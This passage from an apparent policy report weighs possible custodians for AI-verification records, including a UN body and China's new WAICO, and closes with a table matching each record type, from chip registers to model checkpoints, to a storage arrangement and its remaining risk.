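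A UN body would have the strongest formal immunity. The UN's 1946 convention makes its archives inviolable wherever they are, and both the United States and China have joined it. But immunity can also help an institution hide its failures. Hackers broke into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna in 2019, and the public learned of it only when the news organisation The New Humanitarian obtained an internal report the following year. A custodian that handled a breach this way would lose its members' trust, so its treaty should require it to notify members of any breach within days.

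The larger obstacle is political. At the UN in September 2025, a senior White House official, Michael Kratsios, rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres took the opposite view in July 2026, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He spoke in Shanghai the day after China and 28 other countries signed the agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

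WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It promises to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, although China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) described it as outside the UN system. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). The total had reached 38 by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post.

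The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* noted that no G7 or EU member was among the founders. In October the news site Rapporteur reported that China had invited the European Commission to join. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied on 23 October that the Commission had received any official invitation, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. He said that the EU already worked with like-minded partners in the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD, and had recently joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chips and AI supply chains.

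WAICO has no evident role in verification. The Cypriot news site Philenews lists the Chinese government's stated aims for it: coordinating approaches to AI safety and ethics, helping countries that lack advanced infrastructure, cooperating on technical standards, and building skills, particularly in poorer countries. None of these involves inspecting data centres or storing their records.

China's wider policy also makes an intrusive WAICO unlikely. A Chinese position paper for a UN meeting in July 2026 said that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths in developing the technology, ChinaTechNews reported. Expansión's *WAICO* (2026), a Mexican commentary, argues that the new organisations China promotes put state sovereignty first and so leave less room for international supervision of how governments treat human rights. The same preference would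 probably lead Beijing to favour keeping records in China over storing them abroad, even in a friendly country. The on-site design would fit that preference better than central storage would.

Washington would almost certainly reject a custodian in Shanghai, because Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. A headquarters agreement could exempt WAICO from that requirement, but exempting its Chinese employees would be harder. Beijing would object to a custodian in Virginia for similar reasons. WAICO might still nominate one holder of a key share if a group that the United States trusts nominated another and the holders' governments were otherwise independent.

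Custodians independent of both rivals may become harder to find. In August 2026 Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both WAICO and the American-led group. Each country that chooses a side leaves fewer candidates. The relationship between the rivals may also not yet support such an institution. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September 2026 summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

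### A suitable arrangement for each kind of record

None of the three candidates is likely to satisfy both the United States and China as the only holder of readable workload logs. A neutral body is a more realistic choice for less dangerous records, and for fingerprints and encrypted copies. The table's recommendations for registers and inspection records rest on decades of IAEA practice, but its recommendation for checkpoints depends on equipment that nobody has yet built as a complete system.

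| Record | Arrangement with the best-supported case | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and monthly power totals | All members receive them, as with the CTBTO's readings | A state can falsify its power data or leave out military sites |
| Chip register with serial numbers | A neutral secretariat holds it and gives members only national totals | A thief gets a list of targets; hidden chips never appear on it |
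| Frequent telemetry | One custodian abroad holds encrypted copies and another holds the keys, one for each day | A faked reading can hide work or trigger an unjustified release |
| Network traffic | The company keeps the readable data; a neutral body keeps the hashes | The company can destroy the data and accept the penalty |
| Workload logs without attached files | Encrypted copies abroad, with the key divided among independent holders | Holders may collude, or refuse together in a crisis |
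| Checkpoints and training code | They stay on site, and only an agreed result leaves the sealed room | The company can delete them; hidden flaws in the equipment could leak them |
| Inspection records | A neutral secretariat holds them and stores informants' names separately | Employees or member governments may leak them |
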